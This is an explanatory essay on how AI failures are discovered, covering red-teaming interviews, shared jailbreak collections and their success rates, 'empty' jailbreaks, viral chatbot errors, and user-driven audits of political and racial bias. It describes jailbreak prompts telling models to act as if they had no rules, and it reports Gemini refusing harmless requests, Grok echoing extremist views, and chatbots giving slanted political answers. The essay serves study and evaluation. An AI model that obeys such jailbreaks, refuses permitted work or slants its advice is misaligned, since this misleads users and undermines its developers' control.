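Ten of the researchers reused collections of prompts that others had made, and so adopted those collections' lists of harms too. One chose a collection because earlier papers had used it, which made the results comparable. That is a sound scientific reason, but it also means that harms missing from the early collections tend to stay missing. Another researcher, when deciding what to sample, concentrated on illegal suggestions as the "most important and most straightforward" kind and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities. A third found that the hundred or more harmful actions in one collection were mostly rewordings of the same few.

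Public jailbreaks drew some of these researchers into the field. One became interested after seeing Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another collected forum posts by people trying to "tame" a chatbot and sorted their attempts into six kinds of risk. Academic researchers can therefore end up testing the same targets as the public, although the interviews don't show how often this happens.

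The researchers usually measured their results by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful reply. To calculate it, they had to decide what counts as harmful, which they found hard even with forbidden content. They disagreed with existing labels about song lyrics and copyright, and they were unsure whether to count bomb instructions that would not work as a success. One said that only professionals could judge whether a recipe for poison gas was accurate, yet none of the 22 researchers had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

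One researcher did find a failure by comparing replies in two languages. He asked in English and in Chinese whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. The English reply was a harsh warning that it would ruin his sight, while the Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged him to carry on.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that researchers in this field tend to overlook the setting in which people use a model, longer conversations and the needs of particular users. Their evidence supports this for the 22 people they interviewed, only three of whom were from industry. But they recruited by searching two websites for the words "red teaming", so they would have missed people who measure flattery or slanted advice under another name.

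### Whether a broken rule matters

People who probe AI systems disagree about whether offensive output is worth finding. One participant in the 2022–23 interviews accepted that a company needs a polite customer-service bot but doubted that the issue had any deeper importance. Another saw no harm in a rude reply read only by the person who provoked it, but thought the problem became serious when people could trick a social media bot into insulting others. According to Inie and colleagues, most participants worried less about some of the most publicised failures than about security holes and the new risks of systems that take instructions in plain language.

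One participant didn't think anyone should care whether an AI says racist things, but thought the jailbreaks that produced them were still important. He argued that if a developer tries to stop its model from doing something, we need to know whether the developer can. On this view the content hardly matters. A poem with instructions for raising the dead is as good a test as a drug recipe if the developer tried equally hard to prevent both, and the poem is much safer to publish.

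This is a good argument about control. If a company claims that its model always obeys a rule, one broken refusal disproves the claim, however silly the output. But developers train harder against some failures than others, and a model that can be talked into a rude joke may still be very hard to talk into helping with weapons. Control is also a matter of degree. In the early interviews, one participant could not think of a time when attackers had failed to make a model misbehave. Three years later, some 6,000 attempts failed to get a secret out of Irarrázaval's email agent. That was a narrow test, but a rule that thousands of strangers fail to break is different from one that fails after ten minutes.

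The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's briefing *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement that nobody had a solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI. OpenAI explained that its training methods rely on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Jailbreaks provide little evidence about that problem, because a person who gets a forbidden recipe can see what the model has done.

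The argument from broken rules also applies only where a developer has set a rule. No developer told the shopping assistant to refuse to recommend vacuum cleaners, so its slight preference for one brand breaks no prohibition, and no number of jailbreaks would reveal it. A company that can't enforce the rules it wrote down probably hasn't done better with problems it never considered. That is a fair reason to trust its training methods less, but we can't infer from it which other failures exist or how common they are.

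One participant worried that as models improved and invented answers became rare, people would forget what they looked like and stop looking for them. Reports would then fall faster than failures. For example, if a developer cut invented answers to a tenth and users became half as likely to recognise each one, public complaints would drop to a twentieth, and the model would seem twice as reliable as it was.

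## What gets posted and shared

Researchers can also study chat logs and public posts from people who use and probe chatbots. Logs record what people typed even if they didn't think it worth showing to anyone, while posts contain what someone chose to publish. Comment and share counts show which posts other people cared about.

### Jailbreaks that people passed around

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, including 1,405 jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources, such as Reddit communities, groups on the chat service Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Only one website recorded which model each jailbreak was for, and 90% of the jailbreaks there were for GPT-3.5, so the collection is now a historical record.

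These prompts typically tell the model to behave as if it had no rules and leave the user to add a question, so they reveal less than a log would about what people wanted. But some were written for a particular kind of content. One large group of similar prompts demanded swearing in every sentence, and others typically used words such as "explicit", "illegal" and "unethical".

The researchers looked for posts with tags such as "Jailbreak" and for communities devoted to the subject. This was a sensible way to find jailbreaks, but the collection can contain only what posters considered jailbreaks. It misses subtler failures that people don't tag, such as slightly biased mortgage advice.

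Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. Shen, Chen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups of near-copies. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine members, and these lasted 42 days on average. The larger groups lasted 208 days and spread across seven sources. The researchers suggest that people copy and adapt the prompts that work and forget the rest.

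*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that users of the website JailbreakChat voted on whether a prompt worked, and that the site listed the prompts with the most net votes first. A newcomer would therefore start with prompts that were already popular, which is one way thousands of attempts can end up testing only a few ideas.

Part of this activity was never fully public. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on open websites, where developers might see them, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. In a later collection, *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9% of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord. That share may well have grown since, because in December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users. The technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that many of them were moving to Discord, and that X was about to forbid jailbreaking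 in its terms of service. If researchers now find fewer jailbreaks on open websites, the models may have improved, or people may be posting elsewhere.

### What people typed into a free chatbot

The *WildChat* logs record what people asked ChatGPT's models for. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected them from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access, with no account needed, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. The first full release contains 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses.

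The researchers ran two automatic filters for "toxic" content on users' messages. At least one filter flagged 10.46% of the messages, but the two agreed on only 3.73%, so the rate depends heavily on the filter. About 89% of the messages that OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual. Both filters look for things such as sexual, hateful or violent language, so they would not flag an invented court case or a biased shopping recommendation.

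Many of the jailbreaks in the logs were exact copies of prompts from social media. The seven most prominent appeared fewer than 10,000 times in total. Three of these, whose names refer to erotica or "NSFW" material, made up about two-thirds of that total.

Much of the sexual content in WildChat was probably not an attempt to find a fault. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) analysed more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat and found that over a third involved fiction, including fan fiction and erotica. A fairly small number of heavy users produced much of this fiction. One user returned to the same story about a time-travelling news editor in more than 30 conversations. Someone who does this with an erotic story wants the story, just as many people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who pushed against a refusal wanted the information. The sexual content may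 therefore reflect the tastes of a few persistent users more than what most people try when they test a chatbot.

Zhao and colleagues warn that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service with accounts, and that links to the chatbot circulated on certain subreddits. A later release, *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), extends the logs to the end of July 2025 and contains 4.74 million conversations. The version without flagged content has about 3.2 million, so about a third of the conversations contain at least one message that a filter flagged. That isn't comparable with the earlier 10%, which was a share of messages. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), which annotated story prompts, still found erotic and explicit content prevalent in the most recent version.

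People seem much less willing to post sexual material than to request it. *Me and My Bot* (2026) examined Reddit communities for users of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. Sexual roleplay was the main topic of less than 8% of the posts about relationships with the chatbots, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. Some of these communities forbid explicit posts, and the researchers gave each post only one main topic, so a post about companionship could still mention sex. The users also differ from WildChat's. But embarrassment is an obvious reason to keep a sexual conversation private, and it would apply equally if the chatbot failed during it.

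### Conversations that people chose to publish

Most large chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used web archives to find 142,808 such conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of users' messages, less than half the 6.05% it flagged in WildChat. Looking for information was the most common purpose, at about 40%.

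An older site, ShareGPT, asked people for their "wildest ChatGPT conversations", according to *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025). The researchers read a sample from ShareGPT and two collections from hacker conventions, and found that most of the conversations were general-knowledge questions or tests of what the system could do.

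This is evidence against the idea that people mostly publish forbidden content. Someone may create a link just to show a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet, and a web archive can collect that link as easily as a link to something scandalous. A link also lacks the audience of a popular post. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats ShareChat as evidence of what users made public, not of what they ordinarily do in private. The collection also can't show which conversations attracted many readers.

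A newer collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), has a different mix. In September 2026 it held 244,484 shared conversations from nine platforms, including many from ShareChat's list of links. Its description says that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Language models scored the conversations and flagged 6.15% as harmful. They labelled about 84% of the flagged conversations as "misinformation", 13% as sexual content and 8% as jailbreaks. No human annotators produced these labels. The overall rate also depends on which platforms' links are easiest to find, since the models flagged 10.4% of Grok conversations but only 4.1% of ChatGPT conversations.

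The label doesn't show why somebody shared the conversation, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the public brings false answers to light. Someone may have asked for a fake news story as a joke, or published a false answer because they believed it. In the second case, the error is public, but nobody has reported it as a failure.

### The 200 posts with the most comments

To measure selection by attention, a researcher needs both popular posts and posts that few people noticed. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025) had both in *Interrogating AI*, a study of how people played with ChatGPT. They gathered 10,866 posts from the main ChatGPT subreddit, all from roughly the first six weeks after the chatbot's release.

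The researchers began with the 200 posts with the most comments, assuming that these would represent popular uses. These posts leaned towards controversial issues and mostly covered the same topics, so the researchers replaced them with 372 posts drawn at random.

This is direct evidence of selection because both samples came from the same community and concerned almost the same chatbot. The first sample contained posts that many people had responded to, and those posts were less varied than the rest. Anyone who learned about ChatGPT's behaviour from the most popular discussions would have had the same narrow view.

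Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng describe the first sample only briefly and give no counts for it, so we don't know how strong the skew was. People also comment more when they disagree, so comment counts favour controversial posts. A ranking by views or shares might have produced a different set.

In the random sample, 201 of the 372 posts, or 54%, showed somebody using ChatGPT playfully. Another 47 showed a practical use, and the other 124 discussed matters such as technical problems and updates. Playful uses therefore outnumbered practical ones by about four to one.

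Many of the playful posts did not test ChatGPT's limits. In 62 posts, the largest playful category, users asked for its opinions, and in another 49 they asked for nonsense, such as a news report on a World Cup held on the moon. People tested its abilities in 37 posts and tried to trick it in 27, about 7% of the sample, mostly to get around its restrictions. The count of tricks is probably too low, because the researchers replaced posts that Reddit had marked as "not safe for work". Even so, attempts to break rules seem to have been a small part of what people posted.

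### Why some posts travel

Studies of other online content help explain which posts reach a large audience. Berger and Milkman's *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012) analysed nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles to see which ones made the newspaper's most-emailed list. Articles that were useful or provoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to make the list, while sad ones were less likely.

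In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. People were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones, which also tended to be more novel. Replies to false stories expressed more surprise and disgust.

The evidence on moral outrage is weaker. For *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (2017), Brady and colleagues studied some 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They found that each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. In 2021, Burton, Cruz and Hahn found that a model based on these words predicted sharing no better than a deliberately absurd one that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet.

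None of these studies concerned AI output, and chatbot replies may spread for different reasons, but the findings could plausibly apply. A chatbot that insults a user or appears to take sides in politics gives people something to be angry about, while one that recommends a slightly worse vacuum cleaner doesn't provoke anger or awe. Berger and Milkman's result for useful articles suggests that people might also share less dramatic failures, such as a clear warning that a popular chatbot invents court cases, though somebody would have to discover the problem first.

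*Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) describes six motives, illustrated with examples but not tested in a survey. People use screenshots to move a post to another platform, preserve it in case its author deletes it, combine several posts, make a joke, add comments or markings, or discuss a post without giving its author more attention. The study covers social media posts, not chatbot replies, but some of the motives readily apply to both. Preservation is one example, because a developer can change a model overnight and a screenshot may be the only record of what it used to do.

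Zaki and colleagues also point out that screenshots remove context and the order of events. A screenshot of a chatbot's reply may leave out twenty earlier messages in which the user coaxed it towards that reply. A public link would normally show those messages. A fabricated reply can only be shared as a screenshot, because there is no original conversation to link to.

### Miscounted letters and glue on pizza

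Some of the most famous AI errors were simple mistakes or bad advice rather than forbidden or outrageous content. In 2024 people shared chatbot replies that counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. That May, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice apparently came from an old joke on Reddit.

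Readers can check both of these errors at a glance, by counting the letters or by knowing that glue isn't food. The person who posts the error doesn't have to explain it, and readers can enjoy being right where an expensive machine was wrong. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that the public finds dull mistakes as readily as shocking ones.

The subreddit sample contains similar errors. ChatGPT gave one user a list of supposedly six-letter words, most of which had seven or eight letters, and told another that 27 was a prime number. A third user asked for a translation into Cantonese and got Mandarin, a mistake most English-speaking readers could not have checked themselves.

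If Google had instead recommended an oven temperature 20 degrees too low, many cooks would have eaten a soggy pizza and blamed the oven. That error would have been just as mundane and more likely to affect someone's dinner, since hardly anyone would add glue to a pizza. The glue recommendation became famous because everybody could see it was wrong, so its fame is little evidence of how many less obvious mistakes the summaries contained.

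Publicity then brought in people who were looking for more errors. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in a post titled *AI Overviews: About last week* that some of the widely shared screenshots were fake and that some searches seemed designed to produce errors. Another notorious answer was about how many rocks a person should eat, a question Reid said practically nobody had asked Google before the screenshots spread. Google had an obvious interest in making the problem look smaller, but the pattern is the same as with drug side effects, which people report more often once they know what to look for.

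### Jailbreaks with nothing in them

A screenshot can also make a failure look more serious than it is, because few readers can judge whether a forbidden recipe would work. Researchers call a jailbreak "empty" when the reply looks forbidden but is too vague or wrong to be useful.

The term "empty jailbreak" comes from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which Souly, Lu and colleagues published in 2024. They had tried to reproduce an attack that an earlier paper described as often successful, but got replies of little practical use. They then built a test with 313 forbidden questions that scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its reply was. Many jailbreaks did much worse on this test than earlier claims suggested.

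Part of the explanation was that the jailbreaks made the models less capable. When the researchers tried them on a model that hardly ever refused anything, and on ordinary exam questions with GPT-4, the answers tended to get worse. Disguising a question in an odd way to get it past a model's training can also make it harder to answer well.

In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun, Zhang and Tramèr measured how much jailbreaks worsen a model's answers, without having to judge recipes for explosives. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, then jailbroke them and marked the results. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 92%, while others barely reduced it. A jailbreak can therefore produce useful answers, but a screenshot of it wouldn't look any different from one of a jailbreak that produced useless answers.

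The large collections have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak in WildChat as successful if either of their two filters flagged the reply. By that measure, the seven prominent prompts succeeded between 16% and 71% of the time. The filters would flag a reply full of obscenities even if it contained no information, and they might miss an accurate recipe for something dangerous if it was politely worded.

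Shen, Chen and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a prompt as successful only if the reply answered the question rather than just describing the topic. The prompts they tested succeeded 69% of the time on GPT-3.5. But a detailed answer can still be wrong, and one of the most widespread groups of prompts in their collection told the model to make up an answer if it didn't know one.

Many posted prompts rarely work. In *PrompTrend*, jailbreaks from Discord succeeded in 2.8% of tests, those from Reddit in 2.1% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub in 1.3%. These tests used different models and a different method from the 2023 study, so the fall from 69% doesn't measure how much safer chatbots became. But the low success rates do mean that researchers can't treat the number of jailbreaks in circulation as a count of working ones.

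A person who wants attention can therefore post an empty jailbreak with little risk that a reader will expose it.

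## Searches driven by political grievance and suspected bias

Some people test an AI system because they suspect it treats their group or political side unfairly. They usually want proof more than an audience, and they often know which comparison to make. Several of these user-driven audits took place on Twitter, where researchers could later collect the posts.

### Four audits on Twitter

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* covers 17,984 tweets about Twitter's image cropping, the Apple Card, ImageNet Roulette and Portrait AI. ImageNet Roulette was a website that Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen built as an art project in 2019 to expose offensive labels in ImageNet, a widely used collection of images for training AI. Visitors uploaded a photograph and the site labelled the person in it, often insultingly. The Portrait AI app redrew people in the style of 18th-century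 European paintings and often made people of colour look white.

The researchers read 1,800 of the tweets and sorted them by the role they played in the audit. Some proposed a hypothesis about why the system behaved as it did. Others supplied evidence, such as a test image or, for the Apple Card, a personal experience. Amplifying tweets passed on news articles or drew in other users, contextualising tweets connected the case to wider social or technical issues, and escalating tweets mainly expressed anger, surprise or amusement. The researchers then used this sample to train software that labelled the whole collection with 88% accuracy.

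| | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tweets | 11,323 | 2,813 | 1,440 | 2,408 | 17,984 |
| Hypothesis | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% | 20.6% |
| Amplification | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% | 20.5% |
| Context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% | 7.1% |
| Escalation | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% | 46.4% |

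Overall, about one tweet in five offered evidence, while two in three spread the news or reacted to it. The cropping case dominates these totals, and the shares vary greatly between cases. Portrait AI's high share of evidence is a little misleading because many users posted their portraits without meaning to test anything.

Some audits got faster results than others that had more evidence. New York's financial regulator announced an inquiry into the Apple Card two days after the entrepreneur Hansson's first tweet, although hardly any of the tweets about the card contained evidence. Portrait AI's developer apologized in the app's description, explained that the training portraits mostly showed Europeans, and promised a fix, but had not made it by the time the researchers wrote their paper. Four cases are too few to establish what made the difference. The Apple Card had famous complainants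 and a bank that answered to a regulator, while Portrait AI seems to have had a single developer and received little press coverage.

Most participants in all four cases tweeted only once. The researchers argue that these single tweets still mattered because together they attracted journalists and put pressure on companies. That is plausible, but it means the size of an outcry is a poor guide to how much testing people did.

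### What later measurement found

In the cropping case, users ran a popular test in which they put Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell in one tall image, far enough apart that the preview could show only one of them. Twitter's software appeared to show McConnell however users arranged the faces. But the software always cropped the same image in the same way, so repeating a test with the same two photographs added little, and measuring a general preference required many different faces.

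In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who worked for Twitter, tested the company's cropping software on photographs of celebrities. For each comparison between two groups, they drew 10,000 random pairs and recorded which face the software chose. Software with no preference would have chosen each group half the time. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), it chose the white person over the Black person in about 54% of pairs, and the woman over the man in about 58%. The largest gap was between white women and Black men, where it chose the woman 63.5% of the time.

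The users were therefore right that the software favoured white faces, but the preference was much weaker than the Obama and McConnell images suggested. Users had also posted examples in which it chose men over women, but the measurement showed that it favoured women. Another complaint was that it cropped pictures to show women's bodies. In a small check of 100 photographs of each sex, the crop missed the head in about three per hundred, usually because the software had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt.

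One careful Twitter user tested 92 pairs of photographs and found a preference for Black faces. That was too few pairs to tell a 54% preference from an even split, which takes about 625 if the result has to be two standard errors away from 50%. Yee and colleagues suggest that the background may explain the user's result. The user's photographs had a white background, while most of the celebrity photographs had a dark one, and the software may have favored contrast. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining them in pairs, the preference for white men over Black men reversed.

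Twitter was investigating its own product, which is a reason for caution, but it published the code and unflattering results. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, its first detailed reply to the complaints, Twitter said that it had also compared pairs of faces before launch and should have published its method then. In 2021 it stopped automatically cropping standard photographs because it had decided that people should choose how to crop their own pictures.

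The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) was less favourable to the people who had complained. The department's staff analysed applications from nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. They found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, could explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal credit, but often only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

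Women may still have received lower credit limits than men on average. If wives have shorter credit histories because the mortgage is in their husbands' names, their lower limits will appear justified in a comparison of people with similar histories. The department acknowledged that women and minorities still generally qualify for less credit, and at a higher cost. The complaints also exposed a fault in customer service, because the bank had not explained its decisions to customers and made them wait six months to appeal. It dropped the waiting period after the outcry.

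The department also noticed that most of the people who complained had never had trouble getting credit, and complained because the card's terms surprised them. An applicant who was used to rejection would have had less reason to suspect the algorithm, so unfair treatment of that person would have been less likely to come to light.

### Chatbots accused of taking sides

Anyone can test a chatbot for political bias by asking it the same question about two politicians. In February 2023 a Twitter user posted screenshots in which ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Donald Trump's good qualities but wrote an admiring one about Joe Biden. The screenshots spread widely, and Elon Musk called them a serious concern. About two weeks later OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* In it, the company described any political favouritism as a bug, promised to reduce bias,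 and included part of its instructions to the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers.

A year later, users of Google's Gemini found a failure that a single prompt could reveal. Many of them were conservatives who already suspected Google of taking diversity policies too far. They asked for pictures of Vikings, popes, America's founding fathers and German soldiers in 1943, and Gemini drew people of various races, including Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Anyone who knew a little history could see the mistake. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people within days. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people, partly to avoid the faults of earlier image generators, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The fix for one kind of bias gave a different group of users reason to complain. Google also admitted that the system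 had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Journalists and ordinary users soon asked it about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it replied that the subject was beyond its scope. People who disagreed about most other political questions could agree that this was censorship, and the chatbot refused so consistently that users could usually see this in one attempt. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI, then tried 1,360 prompts on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive and reported that DeepSeek's model refused about 85% of them. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek announced no change.

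Musk's chatbot, Grok, replies publicly on X when users tag it, so a failure can be public before anyone takes a screenshot. In July 2025 it praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Some users were deliberately provoking it, while others, including the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, publicised the posts to condemn them. Grok's developer, xAI, deleted posts, apologised and removed instructions that it said had made Grok echo the tone and extremist views of users' posts. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* blames xAI for deliberately neglecting safety guidelines, as well as the users who prompted Grok. The same month, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians, which they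 could see only because Grok displayed its searches. xAI changed Grok's instructions again.

In September 2026 Erica Knight, a Republican publicist, asked ChatGPT to improve a post promoting Vice President JD Vance. It offered to write something neutral but would not strengthen a political endorsement. When she gave it a post promoting Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, it produced an enthusiastic rewrite that called him a "formidable presidential candidate". *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance*, published by the conservative website The Western Journal, presents this as evidence that ChatGPT is innately biased against Republicans. The article quotes other users with similar complaints but nobody from OpenAI.

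### How many pairs a fair test needs

Knight's test used paired prompts, two requests that should differ only in the politician, party or group they mention. If the replies differ in quality or one is a refusal, the tester has some reason to suspect that the name caused the difference. The method is sound, but a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so two replies may differ even if it treats both politicians alike.

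Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of requests to improve a campaign post, at random and regardless of the candidate's party. If someone submits one post for a Republican and one for a Democrat, there is a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) that it will refuse only the Republican's, and the same chance that it will refuse only the Democrat's. If 1,000 people try this, about 160 will get a genuine pair of screenshots that seems to show bias against Republicans, and about 160 will get a pair that seems to show bias against Democrats. If each party's supporters share only the pairs that annoy them, both sides will appear to have evidence that the chatbot is biased against them.

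Something like this may have happened with a viral post in which ChatGPT refused to persuade a user to vote for Trump but made a case for Kamala Harris. Musk replied "True" to the post. Livemint's *Did ChatGPT convince users to vote for Kamala Harris?* reports that another user tried a similar prompt and got an argument for Trump. But the two users may have had different versions of ChatGPT, so the second reply doesn't prove that the first was due to chance.

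A few repeats are enough if the double standard is extreme. Suppose a chatbot refuses all five requests for one party and none of the five for the other. If five refusals fell at random among ten requests, they would all land on the same party only about once in 126 tries. Smaller differences take far more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap by the usual statistical standard, a tester needs roughly this many requests:

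| Refusal rates for the two parties | Requests needed for each party |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,100 |

Running one pair of prompts 1,100 times would still show only how the chatbot handles that pair. A fair test also varies the politicians, topics and wording, starts a new conversation each time, and, where possible, hides the names from whoever judges the replies. Knight wrote one post about Vance and another about Newsom, so the posts may have differed in more than the name. She could have checked by swapping the names and resubmitting both posts.

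A chatbot may also treat users differently. For Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension submitted each political question to ChatGPT four times through the user's own account, twice with memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer on a seven-point scale from favouring Democrats to favouring Republicans.

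Two answers to the same question about local election news differed by at least one point 24% of the time when both had the same memory setting, and 38% of the time when only one used memory. A single comparison therefore can't separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. A publicist who discusses Republican campaigns with ChatGPT every day might also get different answers than a stranger would with the same prompts, although in this study memory tended to move answers towards the user's own party.

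Some testers repeat their questions. The Blaze's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026) reports that a systems engineer known as Zapador gave many chatbots the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, at least five times each. The New York Sun's *Researchers Say AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing Political Perspectives* reports that the data company Anomify asked models to choose between opposing political statements and ran each prompt 100 times. In both tests, most models leaned left. The repetition makes these results unlikely to be due to chance, but few people use chatbots to fill in political questionnaires.

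### What developers and outsiders measure

By late 2025, developers were publishing systematic tests of their own. In October, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* described a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A model scored the answers for five faults, such as expressing a political opinion as its own, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models had about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Answers to calm questions were close to neutral, but emotional questions drew more bias, especially strongly liberal ones.

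OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how often bias appears in the ones that do. The absolute number of biased answers could also be large. In mid-2025 users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and 0.01% of those is 250,000.

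Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* a month later. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with nine kinds of task, such as writing an essay for one side of an issue and then for the other. A Claude model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. A Claude judge could be biased toward Claude, but Anthropic reported similar results with other models as judges and released the test for others to run. Anthropic has since used the test on later models.

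A chatbot that writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty will pass Anthropic's test, but it may still argue only against the death penalty when someone asks what the policy should be. *The Washington Post* tested the second kind of question in June 2026, when it asked six models about disputed policies. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. In Anthropic's own results, Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its answers.

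The newspaper's test was also small. GPT-5.5 gave exclusively right-leaning arguments in one answer, which Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports as about 3%, so each model must have given about 30 answers. That is enough to distinguish GPT-5.5 from Gemini but too few to support The Decoder's statement that even Grok leaned left, since Grok's 40% and 33% correspond to about 12 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones.

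The way testers ask the question can affect the result even more. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, without hedging. According to International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The researchers reached the models through the interface for software developers, whereas the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question in the initial test. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect what its users see. Tapan Parikh, who led the research, replied that simple prompts could get around the apps' restrictions and that the same leanings could affect more general conversations.

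The Princeton study supports part of OpenAI's objection, because ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Someone who searched for endorsements in the app would find very few. The differences the researchers found came mainly from what the answers emphasised.

### Who has a reason to complain

People with a grievance can find failures that experts miss, because they know what fair treatment would look like in their own case. Shen and colleagues note that professional auditors may lack the background to recognise a harm or may not know where to look for it. One of their examples is a group of YouTube creators who concluded that the site was withholding advertising revenue from videos on LGBTQ+ subjects. The creators knew from direct experience which videos lost money, and an outside researcher would have struggled to reconstruct that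 information.

Grievance can also make people persistent, though perhaps organisations more than individuals, since many people in the Twitter audits posted once and left. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, now studies chatbots as well. Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias* reports that the group found in January 2026 that ChatGPT denied anyone named Charlie Kirk had been assassinated. Kirk, a conservative activist, had been shot dead the previous September. The error was serious, but a model whose training data ended before his death could make it without any political bias. People who already suspect bias may notice an error sooner but still misjudge its cause.

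People looking for political bias also tend to test famous names. The Twitter users who tested the cropping software mostly used politicians and other public figures, and the chatbot disputes have centred on Trump, Biden, Harris, Vance and Newsom. A famous name makes a test easy for others to understand and repeat. But developers can anticipate those names, and fair descriptions of presidential candidates are weak evidence that a chatbot will describe candidates for a county school board fairly.

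Organised groups can turn a complaint into official action. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy covering chatbots' answers. Customers who get slightly worse advice about products such as vacuum cleaners have no group like the Media Research Center to complain on their behalf.

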